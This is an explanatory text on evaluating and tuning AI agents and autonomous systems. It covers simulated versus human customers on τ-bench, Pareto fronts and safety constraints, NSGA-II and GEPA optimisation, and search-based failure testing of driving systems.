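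Some developers use simulated tool replies mainly for training, where a few errors may be tolerable. *Democratizing Tool Learning with Environments Fully Simulated* (2026) uses one small model both to write each reply and to score the agent's call. This uses few resources, but if the model misunderstands a tool, the reply and the score may be wrong in the same way. *Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026) checks simulated replies against the real tool's replies for accuracy, completeness and consistency with earlier steps.

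### When 451 people played the customer

*Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2026) compares simulated customers with real people. This study is separate from the comparison of six simulators described earlier. The researchers recruited 451 adults in the United States through Prolific, an online service for finding study participants. Each person read a τ-bench task, played the customer and then filled in a survey. Three people did each of the 165 tasks. Then 31 language models played the same customers. The agent ran on GPT-5.2 throughout, so any difference had to come from the customers or from chance.

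To summarise the results, Zhou and colleagues devised the *User-Sim Index*, which runs from 0 to 100 and averages six scores. Four of them compare behaviour: style of communication, how much information customers give and when, how they deal with uncertainty, and how they react when something goes wrong. Each combines several measurements. If a model does something at rate M and people do it at rate H, the measurement scores

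100 × 2 × min(M, H) / (M + H),

which is 100 when the rates are equal. For example, 29% of people's messages had three words or fewer, compared with 1% of GPT-4o's. That gives 100 × 2/30, or about 7.

The fifth score measures how closely the agent's success rate with simulated customers matches its rate with people. The researchers sorted the tasks into five bands of difficulty and calculated the gap between the two rates in each band. They averaged the gaps, giving more weight to bands with more tasks, and subtracted the result from 100%. The sixth score compares the ratings that models and people gave the agent.

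| Score | People | DeepSeek-V3.1 | Claude Opus 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Style of communication | 87.4 | 45.1 | 32.6 |
| Amount and timing of information | 97.9 | 86.6 | 71.9 |
| Uncertainty and clarification | 88.0 | 74.5 | 46.6 |
| Reaction to errors | 93.5 | 87.6 | 44.9 |
| Agent's success rate | 91.9 | 88.1 | 86.1 |
| Ratings of the agent | 97.4 | 74.3 | 73.4 |
| User-Sim Index | 92.7 | 76.0 | 59.2 |

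The figures for people come from comparing groups of participants with one another. DeepSeek-V3.1 was the best simulator of the 31 models. Claude Opus 4 did worse than the much smaller GPT-4o-mini, which scored 72.1. Among these models, capability alone was a poor guide to how closely a model behaved like a human customer, though newer models might do better.

The index weights its components equally, although some matter more to a developer than others. Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored only 60.3 overall, yet its gap in success rates was no larger than the gap between groups of people. For estimating a success rate, that gap matters more than how often the simulated customer says "please".

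Most general-purpose models made the agent look better than it was when they played the customer, an effect Zhou and colleagues call "easy mode". The agent succeeded in 63.6% of conversations with people and in as many as 77.8% with simulated customers. In one shop task, a person returning an air purifier sent fragments such as a name and postcode, couldn't identify the order and needed eight turns. GPT-4o, playing the same customer, explained itself in full sentences and finished in three. In an airline task, a person told the agent twice that it had the wrong reservation, whereas GPT-4o apologised and told the agent to add three bags to the reservation anyway.

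The agent succeeded less often with four models that other researchers had trained to imitate people or users than it did with real people. Zhou and colleagues attribute this to the models' difficulty in following the instructions rather than to greater realism. Some of the models introduced themselves as customer-service agents.

Asking a model to behave more like a person didn't solve the problem either. The researchers told GPT-5-mini to reveal information gradually, vary its tone and get frustrated on 50 tasks. Its excessive politeness decreased, but it also expressed too much uncertainty and used even more dashes. Its index fell from 70.9 to 64.6, and the gap in success rates grew from 18 to 29 percentage points.

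### Whether the customer was satisfied

Simulated customers also tended to rate the agent more favourably than people did. GPT-5.1's ratings were higher than people's by 55% of the scale for how human the agent seemed and by 18% for overall performance, but slightly lower for whether the agent had completed the task. A developer who relies on simulated reviews may therefore overestimate how much customers like the service.

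The database check also matched human judgments poorly. People judged the task successful in 70.6% of the conversations that had failed the check, and unsuccessful or only partly successful in 33% of those that had passed. The association between the two verdicts was 0.168, on a scale from 0 (none) to 1 (perfect).

This doesn't show that the grader is usually wrong. Customers see the agent's messages but not the database, so someone who is told that a refund is on its way can't tell whether the agent recorded it. Customers may also be unhappy with a correct refusal. When people reported that a policy had prevented the agent from helping, the grader passed the agent 81% of the time. Conversely, a thief who gets a working card from the bank would presumably rate its agent highly. However, Zhou and colleagues note that audits have found errors in τ-bench's tasks and scoring, and a strict comparison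 can reject a different solution that the customer was happy to accept. The bank needs both measurements, and it should read the conversations where they disagree.

### Different models, different customers

In *Lost in Simulation*, Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026) tested whether an agent's score depends on which model simulates the customer. They kept GPT-4o as the agent and ran all 115 shop tasks with each of four models as the customer. The success rate ranged from 67.0% with Claude Sonnet 3.7 to 75.9% with Claude Sonnet 4.5. A developer could therefore appear to improve an agent by about nine percentage points by changing only the simulated customer. Some of the difference may come from newer models having seen the tasks in training.

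The comparison with people used 18 shop tasks at six levels of difficulty, based on how many times the agent had succeeded in five attempts with a simulated customer. People in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria then took the customer's role. Most groups had about 40 people, and each person did four tasks. With Americans, the agent succeeded 30.8% of the time on the hardest tasks, where it had never succeeded in simulation, and 39.0% of the time on tasks where it had succeeded 60% of the time in simulation.

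The first of those results is weaker evidence than it seems, because an agent that succeeds on a task 20% of the time has about a one-in-three chance of failing five times in a row (0.8⁵ ≈ 0.33). Some of the "impossible" tasks probably failed by chance and would have gone better in a second round even with the same simulated customer. Chance is a poor explanation for the drop from 60% to 39%. The average for all shop tasks was about 68%, so tasks that scored 60% in the first round should, if anything, have scored higher in the second. Still, each level contained only three tasks, so one unusual task could have had a large effect.

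How closely the simulated customers matched human participants also varied between groups of Americans. The agent succeeded 50.6% of the time with white participants who mostly used Standard American English and 39.4% with Black participants who mostly used African American Vernacular English. The average gap between simulated and human results was 11.7 percentage points for the first group and 20.3 for the second. Among people aged 55 and over, the agent's success rates were 52.1% for the first group and 33.4% for the second. These differences remained after Seshadri and colleagues accounted for education, experience with AI and task difficulty, but they could not separate the effect of dialect from that of other differences between the groups. Success rates did not differ significantly between countries, although the simulated customers matched Indian participants about as poorly as they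 matched young speakers of African American Vernacular English.

A single average can hide such differences. If the bank tuned its agent on simulated customers who all wrote like the first group, it might never notice that the agent served the second group badly. When Seshadri and colleagues prompted the simulated customer to be less polite, it matched Indian and Kenyan participants better but Nigerian participants worse.

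### How far the two studies agree

Both studies found that simulated customers were too polite and that simulation overestimated the agent's performance on many tasks. In both, simple changes to the prompt were an unreliable remedy. The results on hard tasks are compatible with "easy mode", because simulation can overestimate average performance even if it underestimates performance on the hardest tasks. The success rates with people, 63.6% and 45.2%, are not comparable because the studies used different agents and different selections of tasks.

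The two studies agree less about how much customers write. Zhou and colleagues found that simulated customers were too wordy and sent far fewer very short messages than people did. In Seshadri and colleagues' data, simulated customers averaged 13.4 words per message, close to the Americans' average of about 12.5. Two groups can have similar averages even if one mixes very short messages with long ones, but the studies also differed in their instructions and participants. Because both used τ-bench, their agreement is weak evidence about agents that write software or give medical advice.

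The participants were also playing customers. They brought real typing habits, misunderstandings and impatience, and giving people and models the same tasks made the comparison fair. But they had no money at stake and had to learn what they supposedly wanted from an instruction sheet. Seshadri and colleagues examined 45 failed conversations with people and blamed the customer alone for 62.2% of them, compared with 40% of those with simulated customers. Some of those people may have misread or skipped parts of the instructions. A real customer is less likely to forget which item she wants to return, and if she changes her mind, the agent should follow her new wishes. The agent could therefore succeed less often with role-players than with real customers, in which case "easy mode" would be partly a product of the experiment.

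Other features of the studies have the opposite effect. Zhou and colleagues kept only conversations that a language model rated as good role-play. In a check of 51 conversations, this filter rejected six of the 40 that a researcher found acceptable. Such filtering could remove confused or careless customers, whom a real service still has to help. Participants had also agreed to spend time talking to an agent, whereas a real customer may give up and phone the bank.

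Zhou and colleagues recommend using simulated customers for broad comparisons, then having people repeat a smaller set of easy and hard tasks to check whether the agents rank in the same order. The bank could reasonably use this method to choose between two versions of its agent. The method would be much less useful for estimating fraud, because a participant playing a thief gains nothing by trying a fortieth time, and the experimenter decides how many thieves there are.

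## How is a whole system tuned when its goals compete?

A bank's card agent has many settings, including the language model, the wording of its instructions, the number of identity checks and the point at which it hands a case to a human. Ten settings with four options each give more than a million versions, far too many to test one by one. An *optimiser* is a program that uses the results so far to choose which version to test next. If the bank has several goals, the optimiser also needs a rule for deciding which of two results is better.

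### Dominance and the Pareto front

Suppose that each version receives a score on every goal and that higher scores are better. (Costs and delays fit this rule once they have a minus sign in front.) Version u *dominates* version v if

uᵢ ≥ vᵢ for every goal i, and uⱼ > vⱼ for at least one goal j.

The *Pareto front* is the set of versions that no other version in the comparison dominates. Kumar, Lei and colleagues (2026) give a real example in *Learning to Construct Practical Agentic Systems*. They built agents for τ-bench's shop tasks in several ways, all with the same language model, DeepSeek-V3.1.

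| Agent | Tasks solved | Cost per 100 tasks |
|---|---|---|
| A single prompt, without tools | 11% | $3.15 |
| A fixed workflow written by engineers | 52% | $4.75 |
| A model that writes its whole plan in advance | 15% | $5.14 |
| A model that chooses each step as it goes | 56% | $7.03 |

The fixed workflow dominates the agent that plans everything in advance, because it solves more tasks for less money. The other three are on the front. One of them fails almost nine tasks in ten and is on the front only because it is the cheapest, so a Pareto-optimal agent may still be useless. The front also depends on how reliable the scores are. The test had 54 tasks, so the gap between 52% and 56% is only two tasks. If a second round of tests reversed that gap, the fixed workflow would dominate the most expensive agent too.

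### What a weighted sum misses

The simplest way to combine several goals is to multiply each score by a weight and add the results. Suppose three versions of the card agent have the following scores, which are much worse than a bank would accept but keep the arithmetic simple.

| Version | Share of genuine customers who get their card | Share of thieves stopped |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.95 | 0.50 |
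| B | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| C | 0.50 | 0.95 |

No version dominates another, so all three are Pareto-optimal. If the first goal has weight w and the second has weight 1 − w, the totals are:

- A: 0.95w + 0.50(1 − w) = 0.50 + 0.45w
- B: 0.70w + 0.70(1 − w) = 0.70
- C: 0.50w + 0.95(1 − w) = 0.95 − 0.45w

A's total is at least 0.725 when w is one half or more, and C's total is at least 0.725 when w is one half or less. B therefore never wins, whatever weights the bank chooses.

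Moving from A to B lowers service by 25 percentage points and raises security by 20 points. Moving from B to C lowers service by 20 points and raises security by 25. Any weighting that favours B over A therefore also favours C over B, so B never has the highest weighted sum.

On a graph, B lies below the straight line between A and C. The midpoint of that line, (0.725, 0.725), beats B on both goals. The bank could reach the midpoint on average by tossing a coin to choose between A and C for each request. That might suit some systems, but a thief whom C refuses could keep asking until he gets A.

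Requiring a minimum score of 0.65 on each goal does select B, because A fails on security and C fails on service. Ranking the versions by the lower of their two scores also puts B first.

*Hypervolume* measures the quality of a whole front with one number. With two goals, it is the area covered by rectangles that stretch from a chosen reference point to each version on the front. With (0, 0) as the reference point, the rectangles for A and C each cover 0.475. They overlap by 0.25, so together they cover 0.70. B adds a 0.20 by 0.20 square, which brings the total to 0.74. An optimiser designed to increase hypervolume will therefore tend to keep B.

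The result depends on the reference point. From (0.50, 0.50), A and C cover nothing, while B covers 0.04. A search that found only B would then beat one that found A and C, although from (0, 0) it would lose, with 0.49 against 0.70. In *MoFlow*, Lu, Lozano and colleagues (2026) use hypervolume to compare programs that design workflows for language models. They say that the reference point affects the size of the hypervolume but does not bias the ranking of methods. In general the ranking can change too, so such a comparison is worth repeating from a second reference point.

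### Safety as a limit

In a weighted sum, a large enough gain on one goal makes up for any loss on another. *MoMHa* (Mukherjee and Tanjim, 2026) uses a weighted sum to tune the code that builds a language model's prompts, routes its calls and reads its answers. The score adds accuracy and safety with equal weight, then subtracts one percentage point for every 1,000 tokens, the fragments of text that models process and providers charge for. With the same token use, a version that is ten points less safe and eleven points more accurate therefore counts as an improvement.

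Such a trade can be reasonable if the harm is small, is easy to repair and falls on the people who benefit. For example, a shop might accept an occasional wrong delivery date from its agent in return for much faster answers. But a woman whose card goes to a thief gains nothing from other customers' faster service, and the bank may have legal duties that speed cannot offset. The bank should therefore treat safety as a *constraint*, considering only versions that keep the rate of harm below a stated limit and choosing among them by trading off the other goals. *MOAE* (2026) cites Safe RLHF, a 2023 method that trains language models to be helpful subject to a constraint on harm.

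An agent that refuses every request would satisfy a constraint on safety alone. The bank can prevent this by also setting a minimum share of genuine customers to be served, or by using a safety measure that penalises needless refusals. Mukherjee and Tanjim chose such a measure. Half of their safety score comes from refusing unsafe requests and half from helping with similar harmless ones, so an agent that refuses everything scores 50%. In one of their cases, a user with hepatitis asks the agent to buy tequila, and in the matching harmless cases the user has no such condition.

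Another drawback is that a constraint doesn't reward a version for being safer than the limit. An optimiser may therefore choose a version that barely passes and would fail if conditions were slightly worse. If safety also remains a goal beyond the limit, the bank can choose among safer versions and see how much worse each one does on the other goals.

A strict limit is also hard to check during the search, because optimisers often test each version on only a few dozen cases. By the rule of three, 50 cases without a failure are compatible with a failure rate as high as 6%, whereas the bank wants a rate below 1 in 100,000. The search can reject obviously dangerous versions, but the bank needs a far larger test of the few that remain.

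### How NSGA-II searches

Kalyanmoy Deb and colleagues published NSGA-II, a widely used multi-objective search method, in 2002. It imitates evolution by keeping a population of versions, combining the better ones and discarding the worse. Kumar and colleagues used it to configure agents, describing each version as a list of "genes", each standing for one choice. One gene might select the model that reads a document, and another might decide whether a step uses a prompt or an ordinary program.

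The search works as follows:

1. Test every version in the population on every goal.
2. Sort the versions by dominance. Those that no other version dominates form the first front. Set them aside, and those that nothing left in the group dominates form the second front, and so on.
3. Calculate how isolated each version is within its front, its *crowding distance*. For each goal, take the gap between the scores of its two neighbours and divide it by the range of scores in the front. Then add up the results for all goals. Versions at either end of the range get an infinite distance, so the search keeps the extremes.
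4. Choose parents by drawing two versions at random. The one from the earlier front wins. If both come from the same front, the one with the larger crowding distance wins.
5. Create new versions by taking each gene from one parent or the other at random, and occasionally replacing a gene with another permitted option.
6. Test the new versions, pool them with the old ones and sort again. Fill the next population front by front. If the last front doesn't fit, keep its least crowded members.

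Suppose the population has room for three versions, and the candidates are A, B, C, D (0.68, 0.72) and E (0.60, 0.60). B dominates E, so E drops to the second front. The other four form the first front, and A and C stay because they are at its ends. B's neighbours are A and D, which are 0.27 apart on the first goal and 0.22 apart on the second. The range is 0.45 on both goals, so B's crowding distance is (0.27 + 0.22)/0.45, or about 1.09. D's is (0.20 + 0.25)/0.45, or 1.00. The search therefore keeps B and drops D, whose compromise is almost the same.

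NSGA-II needs no weights and can also handle constraints. Under the rule Deb and colleagues proposed, it ranks a version that meets every constraint above one that doesn't. If neither version meets them all, it ranks the one with the smaller violation higher.

Sorting by dominance becomes less useful as the number of goals grows. If twelve versions had random, unrelated scores, about three on average would be on the first front with two goals, and more than nine with five goals. Almost every version is then best at some combination of goals, so sorting gives little basis for choosing parents.

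### When each test is expensive

Kumar and colleagues ran each search for five generations with a population of twelve, and tested each version on 50 cases. On one set of tasks about basketball's rules for trades and salaries, the search tried 43 versions. Storing and reusing the models' answers cut the cost of that search from $95.44 to $11.90. Results can't be reused this way when each test needs a real car or a new group of people.

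*Multi-objective Bayesian optimisation* tries to get more information from each test. After a few initial trials, it fits a statistical model that predicts the scores of untested versions and the uncertainty of each prediction. It then tests the version that ranks highest on a chosen criterion, such as expected increase in hypervolume, and updates the model with the result. A version with a mediocre predicted score may still be worth testing if the prediction is very uncertain. One common variant, the tree-structured Parzen estimator, divides tested versions into a better and a worse group and looks for settings that are more common in the better one.

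### Tuning the parts together

An AI system usually has several parts, and a developer could tune each by its own measure. End-to-end optimisation judges every change by the results of the whole system instead. Agrawal, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *GEPA*, define it for systems that contain one or more language models. Let θ stand for everything the developer can change, x for a task and m for the information needed to mark it. The system Φ produces the answer Φ(x; θ), and μ gives that answer a score between 0 and 1. The aim is to find the θ that maximises

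E[μ(Φ(x; θ), m)],

the average score over the tasks the system will face. In their definition, θ contains each model's prompt and internal weights. Other searches also choose the models and tools, and the workflow that decides which part runs when. With several goals, μ returns a list of scores, and the search looks for a front.

Tuning each part of a system separately can make the whole system worse. Suppose the card agent looks up pages of the bank's policy before it answers. A developer might tune the lookup by how often it returns the right page. Returning more pages never lowers that rate, so the developer would choose the largest number allowed, say fifty. The language model then has to find one rule in fifty pages, which costs more and makes mistakes more likely.

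Strand, Jakob and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic AutoRAG*, studied *retrieval-augmented generation* systems, which find relevant passages in a collection of documents and give them to a language model. The best number of passages depends on how long each one is, so the two settings need tuning together. When the researchers combined the top-rated option for every part, the system answered 70.2%, 25.4% and 54.4% correctly on three sets of questions. The best of 30 random combinations averaged 77.4%, 27.0% and 70.6% over ten repetitions of the search. This result doesn't isolate the effect of interactions between parts, because the ratings came mostly from public rankings and the random search kept the best of 30 trials. But it shows that a set of highly rated parts can perform worse than the best of several random combinations tested as whole systems.

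The order in which developers pursue their goals also matters. Mukherjee and Tanjim compared a search that considered accuracy, safety and cost together with one that considered accuracy first and cost later. The joint search averaged 0.611 across their tests, against 0.584 for the two-stage search, and used 95 fewer tokens per example. The two-stage search fixed the structure of the code before it considered cost. The joint search could replace two routine checks with a single check that ran only when the model's confidence was low.

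For some systems, developers can calculate which way to change a setting instead of trying out alternatives. This requires a *differentiable simulator*, which is built from smooth equations so that a computer can trace the effect of a small change through them. A car travelling at speed v with constant braking a stops after a distance of v²/(2a). At 30 mph (13.4 metres per second) and a braking rate of 5 m/s², this is about 18 metres. The derivative with respect to a is −v²/(2a²), so slightly harder braking shortens the distance by about 3.6 metres for each extra m/s². The chain rule extends this calculation to a controller with thousands of settings.

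The measure must also be smooth. Whether the car hits an obstacle is a yes-or-no result that a tiny change in braking usually doesn't alter, so the derivative is zero almost everywhere. Developers can instead use the distance remaining between the car and the obstacle. They cannot calculate derivatives through an emulator that runs ordinary Linux or a language model they can only reach over the internet, and choices such as which tool to include have no derivative. Even an exact derivative describes the simulated car, whose brakes may respond differently from the real car's.

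### GEPA and its Pareto set of tasks

Even without derivatives, a developer can use more than a score to improve the system. A transcript of the lost-card conversation might show that the agent cancelled the card before checking the customer's identity, and a language model can read that transcript and suggest a better instruction. GEPA, a method developed by Agrawal and colleagues, automates this process.

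GEPA starts with a pool containing the original prompts and a limit on test runs. In each round, it picks a set of prompts from the pool and runs the system with them on a small batch of tasks. A language model reads what happened, including any error messages or comments from the grader, and rewrites one of the prompts. GEPA then runs the revised system on the same batch. If the score improves, it adds the revised set to the pool and tests it on separate validation tasks. When it reaches the limit, it returns the set of prompts with the highest average validation score.

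GEPA stands for "Genetic-Pareto", but its Pareto set covers individual tasks, whereas the fronts described above cover goals such as cost and safety. Suppose one prompt solves validation tasks 1 and 2, and another solves only task 3. The first has the better average, but GEPA keeps both because the second may contain an idea that the first lacks. It removes any prompt that another dominates across the tasks, then picks the next parent at random, favouring prompts that lead on more tasks. GEPA chooses the final prompt by a single average score, so an ordinary run does not give the bank a range of compromises between safety and speed.

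Keeping these specialists in the pool helped. With the small open model Qwen3 8B, GEPA raised the average score on four sets of tasks from 48.8% to 61.3%, while a version that always revised the best prompt so far reached 54.9%. Over six sets of tasks, GEPA averaged 54.9%, compared with 48.9% for GRPO, a reinforcement-learning method that changes the model's weights. GRPO did better on competition mathematics, but it used 24,000 runs per set, compared with about 3,900 on average for GEPA. *Understanding When Reflective Prompt and Skill Optimization Helps* (2026) points out that GEPA relies on gains in validation carrying over to new tasks.

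### When averages hide bad outcomes

A policy that acts over time, such as a driving program or a customer-service agent, can produce different results each time it runs. Let G be the list of results from one run, with one number per goal, and let u be a *utility function*, which turns that list into a single measure of how good the run was. A developer can average the results first and then apply u, or apply u to each run and then average:

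- utility of average results: u(E[G])
- average utility of results: E[u(G)]

Suppose a policy produces (1, 0) half the time and (0, 1) the other half, and the utility u is the smaller of the two numbers. The average result is (0.5, 0.5), which has a utility of 0.5. But every run has a utility of 0, so the average utility is also 0. A card agent could behave like this if it served half its customers quickly without checking their identity, and checked the other half so slowly that they gave up. Its average speed and security would both look moderate, although no conversation was both fast and secure.

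In multi-objective reinforcement learning, the *scalarised expected return* is the utility of the average results, and the *expected scalarised return* is the average utility of the results from each run. The two are always equal when the utility function is a weighted sum, because the average of a sum is the sum of the averages. They can differ when the function has a floor, a penalty for extremes or any other curve. *A Survey of Multi-Objective Sequential Decision-Making* (2014) recommends the scalarised expected return when someone will use a policy many times and the results accumulate. *An Empirical Investigation of Value-Based Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning for Stochastic Environments* (2024) illustrates the expected scalarised return with a patient who cares about her own cure and side effects, not the average over all patients.

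The bank may need to apply utility both to average results and to each outcome. Its spending on conversations adds up over the year, so its budget depends on the average cost. But excessive checks on one customer do not make up for another losing her savings, so those outcomes may need to be judged individually. *Monte Carlo Tree Search Algorithms for Risk-Aware and Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2022) notes that applying utility to each outcome naturally takes risk into account, but that research on single-agent planning more often applies it to averages.

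Even a single run can be too long to judge as a whole. A car might have a moderate average speed and a good average distance from pedestrians, but still pass one fast and close. *It's a matter of timescale* (2026) describes a third option, which applies the utility function at every time step and adds up the results. This suits dangerous combinations that last only a moment.

### Three searches from 2026

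Kumar and colleagues ran their search on ten sets of tasks with six language models. Two sets had only 18 possible versions, so they tested them all, and they used NSGA-II to search the rest. In one set, the system reads a story and keeps track of where people have moved objects. The two most accurate versions on the front used the same workflow with different models. The version with Gemini 2.5 Flash answered 86% of the 50 validation questions correctly, and the version with gpt-oss-120b answered 84% at about a seventh of the cost.

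That two-point difference amounts to a single question. On 50 new questions, both versions scored 78%, so the cheaper version was the obvious choice unless a larger test found a difference. The same front included a version that answered none of the validation questions correctly, because it cost the least. The highest score in a search is often inflated. On a set of medical calculations, the best version scored 78% in validation but 41.7% on new cases.

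A fault in the surrounding software also affected some of the searches. Two DeepSeek models wrote their tool requests in a format the software didn't recognise, so agents that depended on those requests scored zero and NSGA-II discarded them. The combination didn't work, but an engineer who read the transcripts could have repaired it.

In Agentic AutoRAG, Strand and colleagues replaced the statistical model of Bayesian optimisation with language models. One checks whether each wrong answer came from missing the relevant passage or from misusing a passage the system had found. Another uses this diagnosis, along with model rankings and prices, to propose the next version. The researchers compared this method with random search and multi-objective Bayesian optimisation on 250 healthcare documents. They ran each search ten times, testing 30 versions per run.

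The new method's median front reached 77% accuracy at $0.00074 per question. The strongest competitor, a Bayesian search that started with the results of 30 extra random trials, reached 71.5% at $0.00128. The new method matched that accuracy for $0.00029, less than a quarter of the price. However, these costs leave out the parts that ran on the researchers' own computers. The accuracy figures also come from the same questions that guided the search, and the researchers had removed questions that four trial versions all answered correctly, so the exam is better for comparing versions than for predicting how many real questions a system would answer. On three other sets of questions, the researchers used new questions for the final test, and their method still had the highest accuracy, as judged by a language model.

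MoFlow covers more goals: accuracy, cost, delay, consistency over repeated attempts and robustness to rewording. It builds a workflow one step at a time and explores the possible steps as branches of a tree. Each branch stores a set of achievable compromises instead of one score, so a single search can serve many preferences. Lu and colleagues compared two variants with six other methods on mathematics, programming and general questions. They reran each competitor for each of eleven sets of weights, but MoFlow had to cover all eleven with one search. The first variant's average hypervolume was 10.9% higher than the best competitor's, and the second's was 12.8% higher. The second variant also cost far less to run, but it had learned from data that the first had collected on the same six sets of tasks.

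MoFlow uses a weighted sum to choose from its stored compromises, so it could find and store an option like B but never return it to a user. Its consistency measure also needs to be paired with a measure of success, because a workflow that fails on every attempt would get a perfect consistency score.

None of the three studies includes safety as a goal, and neither does *Engineering Sustainable Agents* (Astekin, Tun and colleagues, 2026), which compared accuracy, delay and energy use on five software-engineering tasks. Of the 66 Pareto-optimal versions it found, 59 used one agent or none, and only one used the full multi-agent design. That is useful guidance for reducing delay and energy use, but such a comparison might make a second agent that checks the first for dangerous actions look wasteful, because it doesn't measure the harm that agent prevents.

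One exception, which Strand and colleagues mention, is a 2025 study by Barker and colleagues that tuned cost, delay, safety and alignment together. Mukherjee and Tanjim's results suggest how much leaving out such goals can matter. A search for accuracy alone produced systems with an average safety score of 0.569, compared with 0.781 for a search that included safety and cost. Part of that gain came from written safety guidance given to the optimiser, since the score fell to 0.716 without it. When safety and cost were counted, the accuracy-only system added nothing to the hypervolume the other systems already covered.

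### Who chooses the point on the front

Mukherjee and Tanjim set the relative weights of their goals before the search began. *MOAE* instead keeps the whole Pareto front and applies a preference at deployment, and MoFlow lets a user supply new weights at any time. Agentic AutoRAG recommends one version but also returns the front. Lu and colleagues argue that people rarely know the right weights in advance, which is plausible for cost and speed, since a bank can hardly judge what a second of delay is worth before it sees what it could get in return.

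Waiting is riskier with safety, because a manager who has already seen an impressive version that just misses the limit has a reason to move the limit. The bank can avoid this by setting its safety limit before the search and leaving the other trade-offs until afterwards. It should also consider who has a say, because the "user" who picks a version in these studies is the company that runs the system, while its customers are the people who lose money to a thief or can't get a card.

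Numbers of people make the choice easier to discuss than scores do. If 100,000 card requests include 100 from thieves, the three versions from the earlier example would have these results:

| Version | Genuine customers refused | Cards sent to thieves |
|---|---|---|
| A | 4,995 | 50 |
| B | 29,970 | 30 |
| C | 49,950 | 5 |

A manager could justify A or C by choosing suitable weights, or B by setting a minimum score for each goal. But the bank wanted fewer than 1 card sent to the wrong person per 100,000 requests, and even C sends five. The bank should reject the whole front and look for a better way to check identity.

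## How does a search through simulated scenarios find failures?

Testers can search for failures by keeping the system fixed and letting an optimiser change the test scenarios, rewarding it for bringing the system closer to failure. When a bank tunes its card agent, by contrast, the optimiser changes the agent and leaves the scenarios alone. Most research on searching for failures concerns driving, where a scenario is easy to write as a list of numbers. If closeness to failure is the only objective, the search tends to return many copies of one crash, or crashes that no driver could have avoided. Testers therefore often reward variety and plausibility as well.

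### A search for pedestrian collisions

Ben Abdessalem, Nejati and colleagues (2018), in *Testing Vision-Based Control Systems Using Learnable Evolutionary Algorithms*, tested an automatic emergency brake in PreScan, a commercial driving simulator. They looked for one kind of failure, in which the system is more than 50% certain that a pedestrian is in front of the car but the car still hits the person at over 30 km/h. Each run took 1.2 minutes on average. The road and weather settings alone allowed 11,242 combinations, so trying everything was out of the question. Their search works as follows:

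1. *Encode the scenario.* Nine values describe each one: rain or snow, fog, visibility, the shape of the road, the car's speed, and the pedestrian's speed, direction and position (two coordinates). Some combinations make no sense, so rules exclude them. For example, visibility must be at its maximum when there is no fog.
2. *Run it.* The simulator moves the car and the pedestrian, and the braking system reacts.
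3. *Score it.* The search records how close the pedestrian came to the area the car's camera covers, how certain the system was that it had detected a pedestrian, and how fast the car was going if it hit the person. A run without a collision can still score better than another, which gives the search a direction to follow.
4. *Select.* NSGA-II, the search method described earlier, keeps the scenarios with the most dangerous combinations of scores.
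5. *Vary.* The search mixes the speeds and positions of two surviving scenarios and makes small random changes, without breaking the rules in step 1.
6. *Repeat* until time runs out, which in this case was after 24 hours.

Ben Abdessalem and colleagues also added a *decision tree*, a model that sorts cases by a series of simple conditions. Every few rounds, they fitted a tree to all the runs so far and continued the search in the regions where more than half the scenarios had failed. One early tree covered 1,200 scenarios, of which 21% failed. The failure rate was 69% among the 230 scenarios with a fast pedestrian, certain walking directions and a curve with a radius of 10 to 40 metres. Over 15 repetitions, the search with trees found 731 distinct failures, while plain NSGA-II found 411 in the same time.

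Three engineers at IEE, a supplier of car sensors, found the dangerous regions identified by the trees easy to understand, since a camera detects pedestrians late on a curve. They suggested a wider camera or a second one. In the earliest results, though, curves had not looked dangerous. The researchers traced this to an error in the system's estimate of the time to a collision, which had caused them to label some collisions as harmless. A search misses any failure that is scored as harmless, so a surprising absence of failures deserves as much investigation as a crash.

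### Predicting a result without running it

Simulator time limits most searches. A *surrogate model* is a statistical model that quickly predicts a scenario's score from its settings, so the search can skip some simulator runs. In *Testing Advanced Driver Assistance Systems using Multi-objective Search and Neural Networks* (2016), Ben Abdessalem, Nejati and colleagues tried this on a system that warns drivers about pedestrians. Their search minimised the distance from the pedestrian to the car, the distance to the most urgent warning area and the time to a collision. Small neural networks predicted all three, with a margin of error. The search discarded a scenario without simulating it if even the most favourable values within that margin would not let it survive selection.

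This reduced the number of simulations per round from 10 to 7.9. Over 40 searches of 150 minutes each, the surrogate version did better than plain NSGA-II on average, but the difference was not statistically significant. Its worst search was also better, which matters to a tester who has time for only one. The surrogate version did significantly better than random testing, and it found dangerous situations that the engineers' manual tests had missed.

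The saving was smaller than it looks, because the networks first needed training data from 1,000 simulations, which take about 33 hours at two minutes each. A 150-minute search has time for about 75 simulations, and the surrogate lets it skip roughly 20 more, so it takes some 50 searches to save as many simulations as the training used. A surrogate is therefore more useful to a team that tests every new version than to one that runs a single campaign, as long as changes to the system don't make the surrogate's predictions out of date.

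Later work widened the search. In *Testing Autonomous Cars for Feature Interaction Failures using Many-Objective Search*, Abdessalem, Panichella and colleagues (2018) looked for failures caused by driving features, such as cruise control and emergency braking, interfering with one another. In *Scalable and Practical Automated Testing of Deep Learning Models and Systems*, Ul Haq (2022) developed two methods, SAMOTA and MORLOT. SAMOTA combines surrogates with a search for violations of many safety requirements at once. MORLOT uses reinforcement learning to change conditions during a run, whereas most earlier searches fixed the weather and lighting at the start.

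### An adversary that prefers likely failures

*The Adaptive Stress Testing Formulation* (2020) describes *adaptive stress testing*, in which a learned adversary picks a disturbance at each moment of a run. The disturbance might be a pedestrian's sudden step or an error in a sensor reading. The system under test reacts, and the simulator reports how likely the disturbance was and whether a failure has occurred. The adversary learns to find the most likely sequence of disturbances that ends in failure.

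Suppose a run has T steps, and let p(aₜ | sₜ) be the probability of disturbance aₜ in situation sₜ. The probability of the whole sequence of disturbances is the product of these terms. Reinforcement learning adds up rewards instead of multiplying them, so the adversary receives the logarithm of each term:

total reward = log p(a₁ | s₁) + … + log p(a_T | s_T) − penalty.

The penalty is zero if the run ends in failure. In the standard form, according to *Adaptive Stress Testing of Trajectory Predictions in Flight Management Systems* (2020), the penalty for any other run is its distance from failure. If the penalty is too small, a likely near miss can score higher than an unlikely crash.

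The logarithms steer the adversary towards several small disturbances rather than one extreme one. If sensor errors follow a bell curve, an error of z standard deviations carries a penalty of z²/2. One error of four standard deviations has a penalty of 8, while four errors of one standard deviation have a total penalty of 2. The second sequence is therefore e⁶ (about 400) times more likely. If both cause a crash, the adversary will select the small errors, which are also more useful to an engineer because they could plausibly occur together.

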